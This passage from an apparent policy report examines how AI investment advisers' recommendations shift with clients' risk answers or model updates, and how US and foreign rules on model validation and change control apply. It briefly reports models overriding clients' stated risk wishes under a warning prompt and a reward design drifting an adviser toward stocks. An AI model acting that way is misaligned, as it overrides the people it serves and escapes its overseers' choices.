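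Stated risk tolerance would be an unreliable basis for advice even if it deserved this much weight. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a US survey that asked 3,712 people the same four-level question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different answer. For 800 of these households, they then asked seven current models, from five companies, what share of the household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model advised every household twice, with only the risk answer changed.

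Replacing the first answer with the second moved the recommended share by 10 to 16 points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, the average was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the movement came from the clients' answers rather than randomness in the models.

Some people's attitudes may really have changed during the 2008 financial crisis, but Bakshi and colleagues found swings of 11 to 18 points in a separate group who answered a similar question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The audit covered single replies from general models, not a finished product with a policy band, and a band would have reduced many of the swings.

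Because the models rely on one answer, they could leave some clients with no stocks. In another test, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households and rated each one's willingness to take risk at 0 out of 10. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, regardless of age, wealth or time horizon. That follows what the client said, but a human adviser would probably ask whether a 30-year-old saving for retirement really meant it.

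### One clarifying question

Bakshi and colleagues tested the effect of asking clients about a changed answer, using scripted replies for 200 of the households. The models saw the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. In one version, the client said the new answer was a mistake, and in another, the client confirmed that the change was deliberate. The researchers compared this exchange with giving advice immediately and with giving the model a written warning that such answers are unreliable.

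| Method | Swing caused by a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with immediate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warning that the answer is unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The clarifying question removed nearly all the unwanted movement, and the models still responded fully when the client had really changed their mind. The warning reduced both the unwanted movement and the response to real changes. In the main audit, it also led the models to recommend an average of 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, to clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk. The warning may make an adviser steadier, but it also leads the adviser to override its clients' stated wishes.

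These results are a best case because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients gave clear answers. A real client might say they are not sure. Still, asking takes little effort and is close to what regulators already expect. FINRA lets brokers rely on a customer's answers unless there are warning signs that the answers are inaccurate, and it tells firms to clarify a customer's intent when the customer's objectives seem inconsistent. A changed answer about risk could reasonably count as a warning sign if nothing else in the client's life has changed.

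### How existing errors can hide a shift

If a client's recommended share in stocks rises from 52% to 65% between March and June, the model may have changed, or the client may have answered the risk question differently. In the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, a changed answer typically moved the share by about twice that much. The firm can find out which happened by giving the client's March answers to the June version of the adviser several times, but only if it kept those answers as well as its recommendations. When the answers stay the same, the recommended share ordinarily varies by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so a 13-point change would stand out.

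A firm can't tell whether either version is suitable just by comparing them. If both ignore the client's $20,000 mortgage payment, their recommendations will match and the new version will pass the test. If an update makes the adviser keep enough cash for the payment, its recommendations will change and the test will flag them, even though they have improved. The firm therefore needs some client profiles for which its experts have decided in advance what advice would be unacceptable, such as advice that would leave a client unable to pay a known bill.

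A new version may also respond more strongly to stated risk tolerance, just as it may to a client's tone. In the audit, changing a client's stated risk tolerance by one level moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's recommended stock allocation by 19.5 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 28.5. If a firm switched from Claude to Gemini and both gave the same advice to clients in the middle, clients one level bolder would get 9 points more in stocks and clients one level more cautious would get 9 points less. With equal numbers of each, the firm's overall average would not change. The firm should therefore track the average separately for each level of risk tolerance.

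The check should also separate clients by age. Replacing the first risk answer with the second moved the advice by an average of 20 points for households under 40 and by 10 points for those aged 60 and over. A firm that tested only profiles like the 58-year-old's could miss a larger change in its advice to younger clients.

Rounding can hide the start of a drift. Ross and Lo found that, without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages their models recommended were multiples of five. Under the Merton formula, with risk aversion of 3 and volatility of 16%, a five-point change in the stock allocation corresponds to a change of about 0.4 percentage points in expected return. The return an adviser assumes could rise by nearly that much without changing its rounded advice to a particular client, and a small further rise would then add five points of stocks at once. Testing many profiles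 helps reveal the drift, because some will be close to a rounding threshold when it begins.

### Whether the adviser's own attitude needs regulating

A defender of the current rules could say that the law should test the advice, not the adviser's attitude to risk. Human advisers don't have to pass a test of their own risk aversion, even though Foerster and colleagues found that who the adviser was explained a good deal of the risk clients took. Competent advisers disagree, and Ross and Lo accept this and do not assume that each client has one correct portfolio. If one human adviser would recommend 52% and another 65%, it seems odd to object when an AI adviser moves from one to the other.

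Risk attitude is also hard to measure. Fish and colleagues found that models' choices between lotteries did not predict how risky their advice was. If a regulator set limits on measured risk aversion, firms could train their models to pass the test without improving the advice. On this view, a firm worried about 65% should narrow its policy band, which applies to the advice itself and is easy to enforce.

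A narrower band of 47% to 57% would stop the move to 65%. But if an unchanged adviser's replies average 52% with a standard deviation of 15 points, about three in four would fall outside the band. The firm would then have to average many replies before advising each client, or send most clients to a human.

The fiduciary duty gives a reason to look beyond the advice itself. The SEC describes it as a duty to adopt the client's "goals, objectives, or ends". If the client and the market are the same in June as in March, the extra 13 points of stocks came from the adviser rather than the client's goals, even if the result is still within a range that other advisers would accept.

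It is also hard to judge fit without relying on someone's attitude to risk, because a person or a model has to decide what share in stocks counts as "moderate". If a firm uses the same language model to write the recommendation and to check its suitability, an update could shift both together, and the check would approve advice it would have rejected before the update. A fixed policy band for the share in stocks would catch only advice that falls outside the band.

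US law already regulates an adviser's conflicts of interest, even when the advice is suitable. Reg BI covers interests that might influence a broker "consciously or unconsciously", but a model's greater willingness to take risk is not an interest in itself. The firm might still have an interest in the shift if it earned higher fees as a result. If its stock funds charged half a percentage point more than its bond funds, moving $650 million from bonds into stocks would bring in another $3.25 million a year. The firm would then have to deal with the conflict even if the shift was accidental. If the fees were the same, the conflict rules would not address the shift.

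Checking each recommendation separately is probably enough for one client, provided the check covers the client's capacity for loss as well as tolerance for risk, but it cannot reveal that the advice to 100,000 clients has shifted together. Regulators could require a firm to investigate when its advice to clients whose circumstances have not changed moves by more than a set amount, and to justify the new advice by the clients' needs or by evidence about the market. They would not have to decide how risk-averse an AI adviser should be. A firm that had deliberately raised its return forecast could still recommend 65% and defend it, but one that discovered the change only through its monitoring would have to find the cause before it let the new advice continue.

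## Validating the model: SR 11-7 and the guidance that replaced it

Monitoring an AI adviser's recommendations reveals a shift only after clients have started to receive the new advice. Validation should find it earlier, because people who did not build the model test it critically before the firm relies on it and keep testing it afterwards. In the US, only banks have detailed guidance on how to do this. From April 2011, the main guidance was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes language models. SR 11-7 is still worth studying because it describes a fuller procedure than its replacement and banks had 15 years to build their validation teams around it.

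### A fine-tuned AI adviser under SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative as long as the output was a quantity, and the possible uses listed included managing client assets. An AI adviser that reads a client's answers and recommends 65% in stocks fits this definition reasonably well. A bank would have gained little by arguing that a conversation about retirement is not a quantitative estimate, because the guidance called for rigorous controls on more qualitative methods too.

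Suppose a bank fine-tunes its AI adviser on past client conversations to make its tone friendlier. The training also lowers the adviser's risk aversion from 3 to 2.4, and the average stock allocation it recommends for the 58-year-old client rises from 52% to 65%.

A validator who assesses conceptual soundness reviews the model's design and the evidence for the methods its developers chose. With a conventional optimiser, a program that calculates the best portfolio from stated assumptions, the validator would see the shift because risk aversion is a number in the file that somebody would have had to change. The fine-tuned model has no such number, but the validator can read the training conversations and work out what share in stocks was recommended to moderate clients. If that share is 65%, the cause of the shift is fairly clear. If the conversations rarely mention allocations, the validator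 will get no warning of the shift from this review.

The regulators also wanted developers to state a model's purpose clearly. "Helpful, personal investment advice" is compatible with both 52% and 65%, so a validator would have no reason to reject either. A bank could specify the intended risk attitude by requiring the adviser's average recommendation for this client, using the bank's own forecasts, to be between 47% and 57%. The fine-tuned version would then fail validation because its 65% average is above that range.

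Ongoing monitoring checks that a model in use still performs as intended. SR 11-7 told banks to look for changes in products, exposures, activities, clients and market conditions that might make a model out of date. These changes all happen outside the model, so the list suits a credit model that stays the same while borrowers change. It omits changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning or a supplier's update, which alter an AI adviser even when its clients and the market stay the same.

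Benchmarking, which the regulators suggested as part of monitoring, works better. The bank could run a simple optimiser alongside the AI adviser, using the bank's return forecast and a fixed risk aversion of 3 for moderate clients. Before the fine-tuning, both would recommend 52% on average. Afterwards, the AI adviser would recommend 65% and the optimiser still 52%. If the bank had instead deliberately raised its forecast from 4% to 5% and passed it to both systems, both would have moved to 65%, with no gap between them. The benchmark should not be another language model from the same supplier, since one update could change both.

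All of this depends on what SR 11-7 called effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The regulators thought effective challenge required the right incentives, competence and influence. If the bank earns more from stock funds than bond funds, its wealth business has an incentive to accept the shift. Few validators know both portfolio theory and language models well. A validator who objects to a supplier's new version will have little influence if the supplier is about to withdraw the old one and the bank has no other adviser.

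The regulators asked banks to review every model at least once a year and, in the detailed guidance attached to the letter, to validate material changes as well. Here, the developers wanted only a friendlier tone, so they would probably call the change cosmetic, and the bank would skip the tests that could prove them wrong. It is safer to classify a change by its measured effect on recommendations than by its purpose. A supplier's unannounced update would not go through this process. If it arrived the day after the yearly review and monitoring missed it, clients could receive the new advice for a year.

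### Why outcomes analysis is slow to reveal a shift

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. In back-testing, its best-known form, the bank compares forecasts with results from a period the developers did not use to build the model. The frequency of the comparison should match the forecast's horizon. A bank can check one-day forecasts of trading losses about 250 times a year, but ten-year forecasts of stock returns produce only one result per decade.

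Checking the forecast against each year's return would barely help. Suppose an update raises the adviser's expected excess return from 4% to 5% a year. With volatility of 16%, the average return over ten years has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is five times the difference the bank is trying to detect. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the bank would need

years of returns = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² / 1²

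or about 2,000 years. Having 100,000 clients does not shorten the wait, because they all own much the same stocks and experience the same market each year.

If the update changed only the adviser's risk attitude, the bank would find no incorrect forecast. It could compare returns on the 65% and 52% portfolios, but this would usually favour the shifted adviser. With an average excess return of 4%, volatility of 16% and normally distributed returns, stocks beat the safe asset in about 60% of years. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that estimates of risk and loss can become too optimistic in good times, and told banks that validation was an important check at such times.

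A bank can see some outcomes within weeks, such as how often human advisers override a recommendation or how many clients sell after a small fall in prices. These are only rough guides, because clients also sell for reasons unrelated to the advice. The share of stocks in the recommended portfolio is available immediately and measures the shift in risk attitude directly, so the bank has little reason to wait for returns.

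When a validation tool worked poorly, SR 11-7 told banks to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management and consider restricting the model's use. A bank using an AI adviser could average nine replies for each client and send the recommendation to a human if the average is more than 10 points from the benchmark. If single replies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the bank would send a human the recommendations for about 5% of clients like the 58-year-old when the adviser hasn't changed, and about 73% after the shift to 65%. The staff handling those cases would quickly notice the increase.

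### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge. The OCC issued the same guidance to its banks as Bulletin 2026-13. In the accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet from its handbook for examiners.

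The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does more than traditional community banking. Total assets are a poor guide to an AI adviser's reach, because money that a bank manages for clients generally does not appear on its balance sheet. The 100,000 clients in the earlier example, who have $5 billion between them, could all belong to a trust bank far below the threshold.

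The new guidance also narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A robo-adviser that adds up questionnaire points and looks up the matching portfolio might no longer count as a model, unless someone used financial theory to design its table of portfolios.

SR 11-7 listed damage to a bank's reputation as a possible result of model risk. The Federal Reserve removed reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, and SR 26-2 defines model risk as "adverse financial consequences". If an AI adviser takes too much risk with clients' money, the clients bear the direct loss. The bank may suffer mainly through complaints, lost business and lawsuits, so it could rate the model as less important than one that sets the bank's own reserves.

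SR 26-2 drops the minimum of one review a year. It also has no general call to validate material changes, although the frequency and scope of changes help determine when and how often a bank validates. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model sooner if it takes precautions. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, advises banks to do this rarely, with temporary restrictions and a deadline for finishing validation. A bank with an AI adviser might be tempted to start using every update before finishing validation.

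Above all, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls this power a backstop. An examiner could use it if an AI adviser led a bank to break its fiduciary duties, but a shift from 52% to 65% would be harder to act on. Regulators have usually associated unsafe or unsound practices with an abnormal risk of loss to the bank, whereas this shift adds risk for clients, who may each still hold a defensible portfolio.

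Another footnote leaves AI advisers outside the guidance by excluding generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving." Banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for these systems. SR 26-2 still applies to other AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of a loan default. A bank may still use the SR 11-7 procedure on an AI adviser, and a careful one probably would, but the agencies no longer ask it to.

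### A language model that feeds an optimiser

Many banks will not let a language model choose the whole portfolio. Suppose instead that the model reads the client's questionnaire and conversation and gives a risk score from 1 to 10, and a conventional optimiser converts the score into a level of risk aversion and calculates the allocation. A score of 5 might mean risk aversion of 3 and 52% in stocks, and a score of 6 risk aversion of 2.4 and 65% in stocks.

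The optimiser is probably a model under SR 26-2, because it uses financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The language model is generative AI, which the guidance excludes. If an update makes the language model score the 58-year-old at 6 instead of 5, the entire shift happens outside the guidance's scope. The optimiser still handles a score of 6 correctly, so a validator who tests only the optimiser will pass it.

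The agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, and they include dependencies between models in their description of aggregate risk. The validator of the optimiser should therefore check where the score comes from and whether it is stable. These checks require much less work than validating the system that produced the score. SR 11-7 would have given the validator a stronger reason to test the language model as well, because it extended validation to all of a model's components, including inputs.

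The split also gives banks an odd incentive to replace simpler models with ones that are harder to understand. A statistical regression that calculates a client's risk score is likely to be within the guidance, but a language model that replaces it and produces the same score is outside.

The guidance does not define generative AI, which leaves some cases unclear. A bank could read the probabilities the language model assigns to the scores 1 to 10 without letting it generate text, much as Buchanan and Foster read a model's preferences between two portfolios. The model would then work like an ordinary classifier, and the bank and its examiner could reasonably disagree about whether the guidance covered it.

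A bank that wants to catch the shift should test the whole chain. It can keep the client and the optimiser fixed, change only the version of the language model, and compare both the scores and the final allocations. If it compares only the allocations, a limit inside the optimiser could hide a change in the scores.

### Validating a model without its weights

Most banks will buy access to a language model from a vendor that keeps the weights secret. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but they still expect a bank to understand the design and performance of the products it buys and to monitor them. The new guidance streamlines these expectations, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The exclusion means that none of this applies directly to an AI adviser, though the methods would still work.

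The longer text of SR 11-7 advised banks without access to a vendor's code to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and watching the output. A tester without access to the adviser's weights could add the $20,000 mortgage payment to the 58-year-old's profile. If the adviser still recommends 65% in stocks, which leaves too little in other assets to cover the payment, it has failed the test.

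The bank can also examine everything it added, including its written instructions, fine-tuning examples and the data it supplies to the adviser. It cannot see what the supplier trained the model on, or whether the supplier steers the model's activations while it runs. It also cannot prove that a version with the same name is the same model as last month. Repeating the same tests every week gives it some evidence, but the tests could miss a small change.

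SR 26-2 allows outside parties to validate a vendor's product. A vendor that will not show its model's weights to every bank might show them to one independent validator, which could inspect the model and report to all the banks. The validator would still have to test each bank's adviser separately, because a bank's own instructions and fine-tuning can change the adviser's risk attitude.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article, describes traditional validation before deployment as "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors update continuously. That is fair if validation means establishing how a model will behave in every use. But a bank can still check whether a new version gives the same advice as the old one to a fixed set of clients, provided the supplier offers a fixed version and keeps it available during the tests.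 With 20 client profiles and 155 replies for each, the check requires 3,100 replies from the new version, which is modest for a system that advises 100,000 people.

### The planned request for information and the OCC's framework for examiners

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC promised this request for information "in the near future". Such a request imposes no rules, but it lets agencies collect comments before deciding whether to act. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

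They have instead consulted the public on vendors. On 11 September, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed guidance on managing third-party risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They extended the comment period in November, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced. The final guidance could affect AI advisers more than SR 26-2 does, because so many of them will run on a vendor's model.

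On 4 November, the OCC also published, on its own, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC adopted the term "super intelligence" after an executive order and uses it for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than people. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) says that the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI. In the boundary case, an examiner could therefore use the bulletin for the optimiser and the framework for the language model that feeds it.

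The framework covers changes more fully than SR 26-2. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises it in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may reassess the risks of each use after a material change, and may adapt its validation to how fast a model changes, how much its answers vary and whether a third party keeps updating it. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The factors in a risk assessment include the effect on customers and the links between systems, so an examiner would have a reason to ask how the language model's scores affect the optimiser.

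Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An examiner can ask a bank whether it tested its AI adviser after the June update, but could not cite the framework as a standard that the bank had breached.

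The OCC's examples of use include credit decisions, payments, customer service and market activities. The list is open-ended but does not mention investment advice. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its consequences, the system's delegated authority and the amount of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. An AI adviser that trades automatically for 100,000 clients would rank high under this approach. One that drafts suggestions for human advisers would rank lower, although a shift in its risk attitude could still reach clients if the advisers usually approve the drafts.

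### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Three other countries have taken the opposite approach to scope. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed its Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025.

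| Guidance | Firms | Generative AI | Changes to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | One factor in when and how often to validate |
| SS1/23, UK | Banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, if they have approval to set their capital with their own models | Not excluded, and outputs may be qualitative | A policy for approving changes, and independent validation that continues after first use |
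| E-23, Canada | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Within a definition that expressly includes AI | Review of modified models as well as new ones |
| MAS proposal, Singapore | All financial institutions, including financial advisers | Expressly included, along with AI agents | Change management as one of the controls on an AI system throughout its life |

Because SS1/23 covers qualitative outputs, a British bank could not easily argue that its AI adviser is exempt because it only produces conversation. But SS1/23's scope depends on whether a bank has approval to use capital models, which has nothing to do with investment advice. One bank may have to apply SS1/23 to its AI adviser while a competitor without that approval does not, even if both use the same language model. The PRA also expects firms to validate their own use of a vendor's model and to make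 a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

The Singapore proposal would apply most broadly because it includes advisory firms that are not banks. Canada's guideline would cover more banks than SS1/23 does, but usually not independent advisory firms. In each country, a firm still has to decide what counts as a material change. If a bank decided that only a new supplier or a new purpose was material, a routine update could raise the 58-year-old's recommended allocation by 13 points without a full review.

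### The dispute over the US exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a speech on 27 April, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose, and that a new and fast-changing technology may need a different approach. Davis Polk also reports that the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas.

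American Banker's opinion article adds that slow validation can also be harmful, as when a bank cannot use AI to defend itself against hackers because its procedures were designed for models of loan losses. The article notes that other laws still govern what banks do with AI's output, so it does not treat the exclusion as permission to do nothing. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker likewise argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

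Critics object that the agencies have left the hard questions to the banks. One question raised in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited risks from AI in urging regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

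State regulators have started to fill the gap. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A state examiner may therefore ask about an AI adviser even at a bank too small for SR 26-2 to matter much.

The case for the exclusion is much stronger for cyber defence than for investment advice. A bank under attack may lose a lot if it waits two weeks for a validation report, but the 58-year-old loses very little if the bank keeps the old adviser for two more weeks while testing the new one. Rapid change is also a reason to test more often, and the agencies could have excluded urgent security tools without excluding every language model.

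Advice may have received so little attention because Federal Reserve supervisors were, as Bowman put it, "prioritizing those matters that lead to a bank's failure". An unannounced shift in risk attitude could add $195 million to clients' losses in a market fall without threatening the bank. Supervisors focused on the bank's survival have little reason to look for such a shift, so any action is more likely to rest on the bank's fiduciary duties to its clients.

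## Controlling model changes in advisory and brokerage firms

Most investment advisers and brokers are not banks, so bank supervisors never expected them to follow SR 11-7 or its replacement. No SEC or FINRA rule specifically requires them to validate a language model or retest it after an update. But they must write procedures reasonably designed to keep them within the law, supervise their business and keep records of their advice. The SEC has enforced these general duties against firms with faulty models. Since 2011, three advisory groups whose models contained errors or unauthorised changes have paid nearly $600 million in penalties and repayments.

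### The compliance rule for investment advisers

Under Rule 206(4)-7, known as the compliance rule, every adviser registered with the SEC must adopt written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act. It must also implement them, review them at least once a year and appoint a chief compliance officer. Inadequate procedures are a violation in themselves, even if no client has lost money. This matters for the 58-year-old client because the move from 52% to 65% in stocks may look successful until the market falls.

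When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it expected the procedures to cover how a firm manages portfolios, whether those portfolios match clients' objectives, and whether the firm's statements to clients are accurate. In 2017, SEC staff suggested more specific procedures for robo-advisers, including testing their code before release and periodically afterwards, checking that changes to the code would not harm client accounts, and overseeing any outside company that develops or runs it.

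The 2017 guidance is not binding, but it comes close to describing change control, which is a procedure for approving, testing and recording every change to a system. The staff had in mind software that changes when a programmer edits the code. An AI adviser's recommendations can also change when the supplier replaces the model or an employee rewrites a paragraph of its instructions. A firm whose procedures cover only code might not test either of these changes.

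The compliance rule requires reasonable procedures, not perfect ones. A firm that tested an update carefully but missed a small shift has probably complied. Because suppliers replace their models often, a firm that never asked whether its supplier had changed the model would have a weaker defence.

### What FINRA requires of brokers and what it suggests

Brokers have a similar duty under FINRA's Rule 3110. A firm must have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

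The specific controls in the chapter are optional. FINRA lists steps that firms "may want to consider", including a formal approval process, thorough testing, and ongoing checks of prompts and outputs. It also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. A broker could use the version record to quickly check whether the client's March and June recommendations came from the same version.

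FINRA also warns that a poorly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors. A reward is the score that a model is trained to increase. Suppose a broker trains its AI adviser on customers' satisfaction ratings, collected a year after each recommendation. Stocks beat the safe asset in most years, so recommending more stocks would tend to earn better ratings. Training could therefore shift the adviser towards stocks without anyone at the firm choosing that. FINRA suggests guardrails and human checks for agents, but it doesn't suggest a specific test for this fault.

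Its suggestions draw on brokers' current uses of AI, which are mostly internal. The most common is summarising documents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website, lists six kinds of agent that firms are exploring, including ones that talk to users, write software and execute trades. None has the stated purpose of recommending portfolios. But even a summarising tool can affect advice if it starts shortening "wants growth but is frightened of losses" to "wants growth" after an update.

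### What the records show

SEC rules require advisers to keep written communications with clients about their recommendations for five years. Brokers must generally keep business communications for three years. These rules therefore cover a chat in which an AI adviser recommends 65% in stocks. But no rule expressly requires the firm to record which model version wrote the recommendation, so an examiner could see that the advice changed but not find out why.

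| Control | Investment adviser | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures suited to the business | Duty | Duty |
| Keeping advice sent to clients | Duty | Duty |
| Testing the AI before and after release | SEC staff suggestion | FINRA suggestion |
| Storing prompts and outputs that are not client communications | No specific rule | FINRA suggestion |
| Recording the model version and dates of use | No specific rule | FINRA suggestion |

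Ignoring a suggestion in Ruppert's post could still count against a firm. The post creates no new requirements, according to its disclaimer, but firms must still meet existing ones. If a broker could not explain a sudden change in its advice, an examiner assessing the broker's supervision would reasonably ask why it had not kept a simple log of model versions.

### Three firms whose models went wrong

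The SEC's orders against AXA Rosenberg, Aegon and Two Sigma concern conventional quantitative models, not language models. All three firms settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's reading of their duties.

AXA Rosenberg managed money using one program to estimate risks and another, the optimiser, to choose the portfolio. In 2007, the firm put a new version of the risk program into use. The new version sent some figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the software did not convert them all to the same scale. A figure of 5% sent as 0.05 and read as a percentage would count as only 0.05%. As a result, the optimiser gave too little weight to risks shared by many stocks, such as exposure to one industry. In effect, the system's tolerance for those risks had increased without anyone deciding that it should.

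An employee found the error in June 2009. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told colleagues to keep quiet and refused to have it fixed immediately, according to the SEC. The firm corrected the error later that year but told clients only in April 2010, after learning that the SEC planned to examine it. In the meantime, it blamed poor results on market volatility. Rosenberg paid a separate $2.5 million penalty and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry.

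In the 2018 case, an investment manager owned by the insurer Aegon supplied models for mutual funds and other products sold under the Transamerica name. An inexperienced junior analyst had developed the models alone, and the firm did not make sure that they worked before relying on them. When the companies discovered numerous errors in the models, they stopped using them without telling investors about the errors. Comparing a new version with an old one would not have helped, because the errors were in the original models, which nobody had properly validated.

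Two Sigma, a quantitative investment manager in New York, kept settings for its trading models in a database that many employees could edit. By March 2019, staff had recognised that this made the models vulnerable, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. In January 2025, the SEC found that an employee had changed more than a dozen models without authorisation during that period.

The SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, in September 2025, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. The SEC alleges that Wu altered a setting meant to stop new models from duplicating the forecasts of models the firm already used. His models then appeared to contribute more than they did, which raised his pay. Some client funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others earned about $165 million less.

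| Firm | How long the problem lasted | Who found it | What the firm paid | Duties breached, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | About two and a half years, from 2007 to 2009 | An employee | $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty | Ban on misleading clients, compliance rule |
| Aegon and Transamerica | The conduct ran from 2011 to 2015 | The companies themselves | $97.6 million, including penalties, all for investors | Ban on misleading investors, compliance rule |
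| Two Sigma | Over four years for the known weakness, and nearly two for Wu's alleged changes | The firm itself | $165 million to clients and $90 million in penalties | Fiduciary duty, compliance rule, duty to supervise staff, whistleblower protection |

In all three cases, people inside the firm knew about the problem before clients or regulators did, and the firm was slow to act or to tell investors. A change-control procedure therefore needs someone who can stop a model without permission from the people who built it or earn money from it.

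### How closely Two Sigma resembles an edited AI adviser

Quietly adding "favour growth a little more" to an AI adviser's instructions would closely resemble what the SEC accuses Wu of doing. The firm would be running a different system from the one it approved, under the same name, and investment returns may not reveal the change early. The SEC acted against Two Sigma even though some clients had gained from the changes. A firm would therefore be unwise to defend such an edit by pointing out that a portfolio with 65% in stocks had earned more than one with 52%.

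The Two Sigma case is a weaker technical parallel if the firm fine-tunes the model. Wu allegedly changed stored settings, which Two Sigma could have compared with the approved values. A firm can check written instructions the same way. Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the approved ones would show that the weights had changed, but not whether or how the adviser's risk attitude had changed. If the supplier keeps the weights secret, the firm cannot make the comparison.

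A supplier's update is also a harder legal case. In the Two Sigma settlement, the SEC relied on the firm's failure to supervise its own employee and on its long delay after staff had recognised the weakness. A supplier's engineers do not work for the advisory firm, which may not know that they have changed anything. The SEC could still argue that any firm using a supplier's model should expect updates and prepare for them. That seems reasonable, but the settlement does not establish it. The settlement is strong support for action over an employee's unauthorised edit, but much weaker support for action over a supplier's update that the firm had tried to detect.

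### What SEC examiners look for

In November 2021, SEC examiners published a risk alert on firms that give automated advice. Nearly all the firms they had examined received a letter listing deficiencies. Many did not test whether their platforms' advice matched clients' objectives, and some lacked adequate procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended. The examiners also described better practices at some firms, including letting only certain staff edit the algorithm and requiring notice to compliance staff before any substantive change.

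The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) gives four checks for automated advice. Examiners generally assess whether:

- the firm's claims are fair and accurate
- its operations and controls match what it has told investors
- its algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies
- it has controls to confirm that the advice meets its legal obligations.

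The 65% recommendation would probably pass the check against the client's profile because it is inside the firm's policy band. The check against disclosures could catch the shift if the firm had told clients that it tests every update but had not done so. None of the four checks expressly involves comparing June's advice with March's. Examiners also review whether firms have adequate procedures for supervising AI, but the tasks they list, such as fraud detection and trading, do not include giving advice. The priorities are the staff's views and have no legal force.

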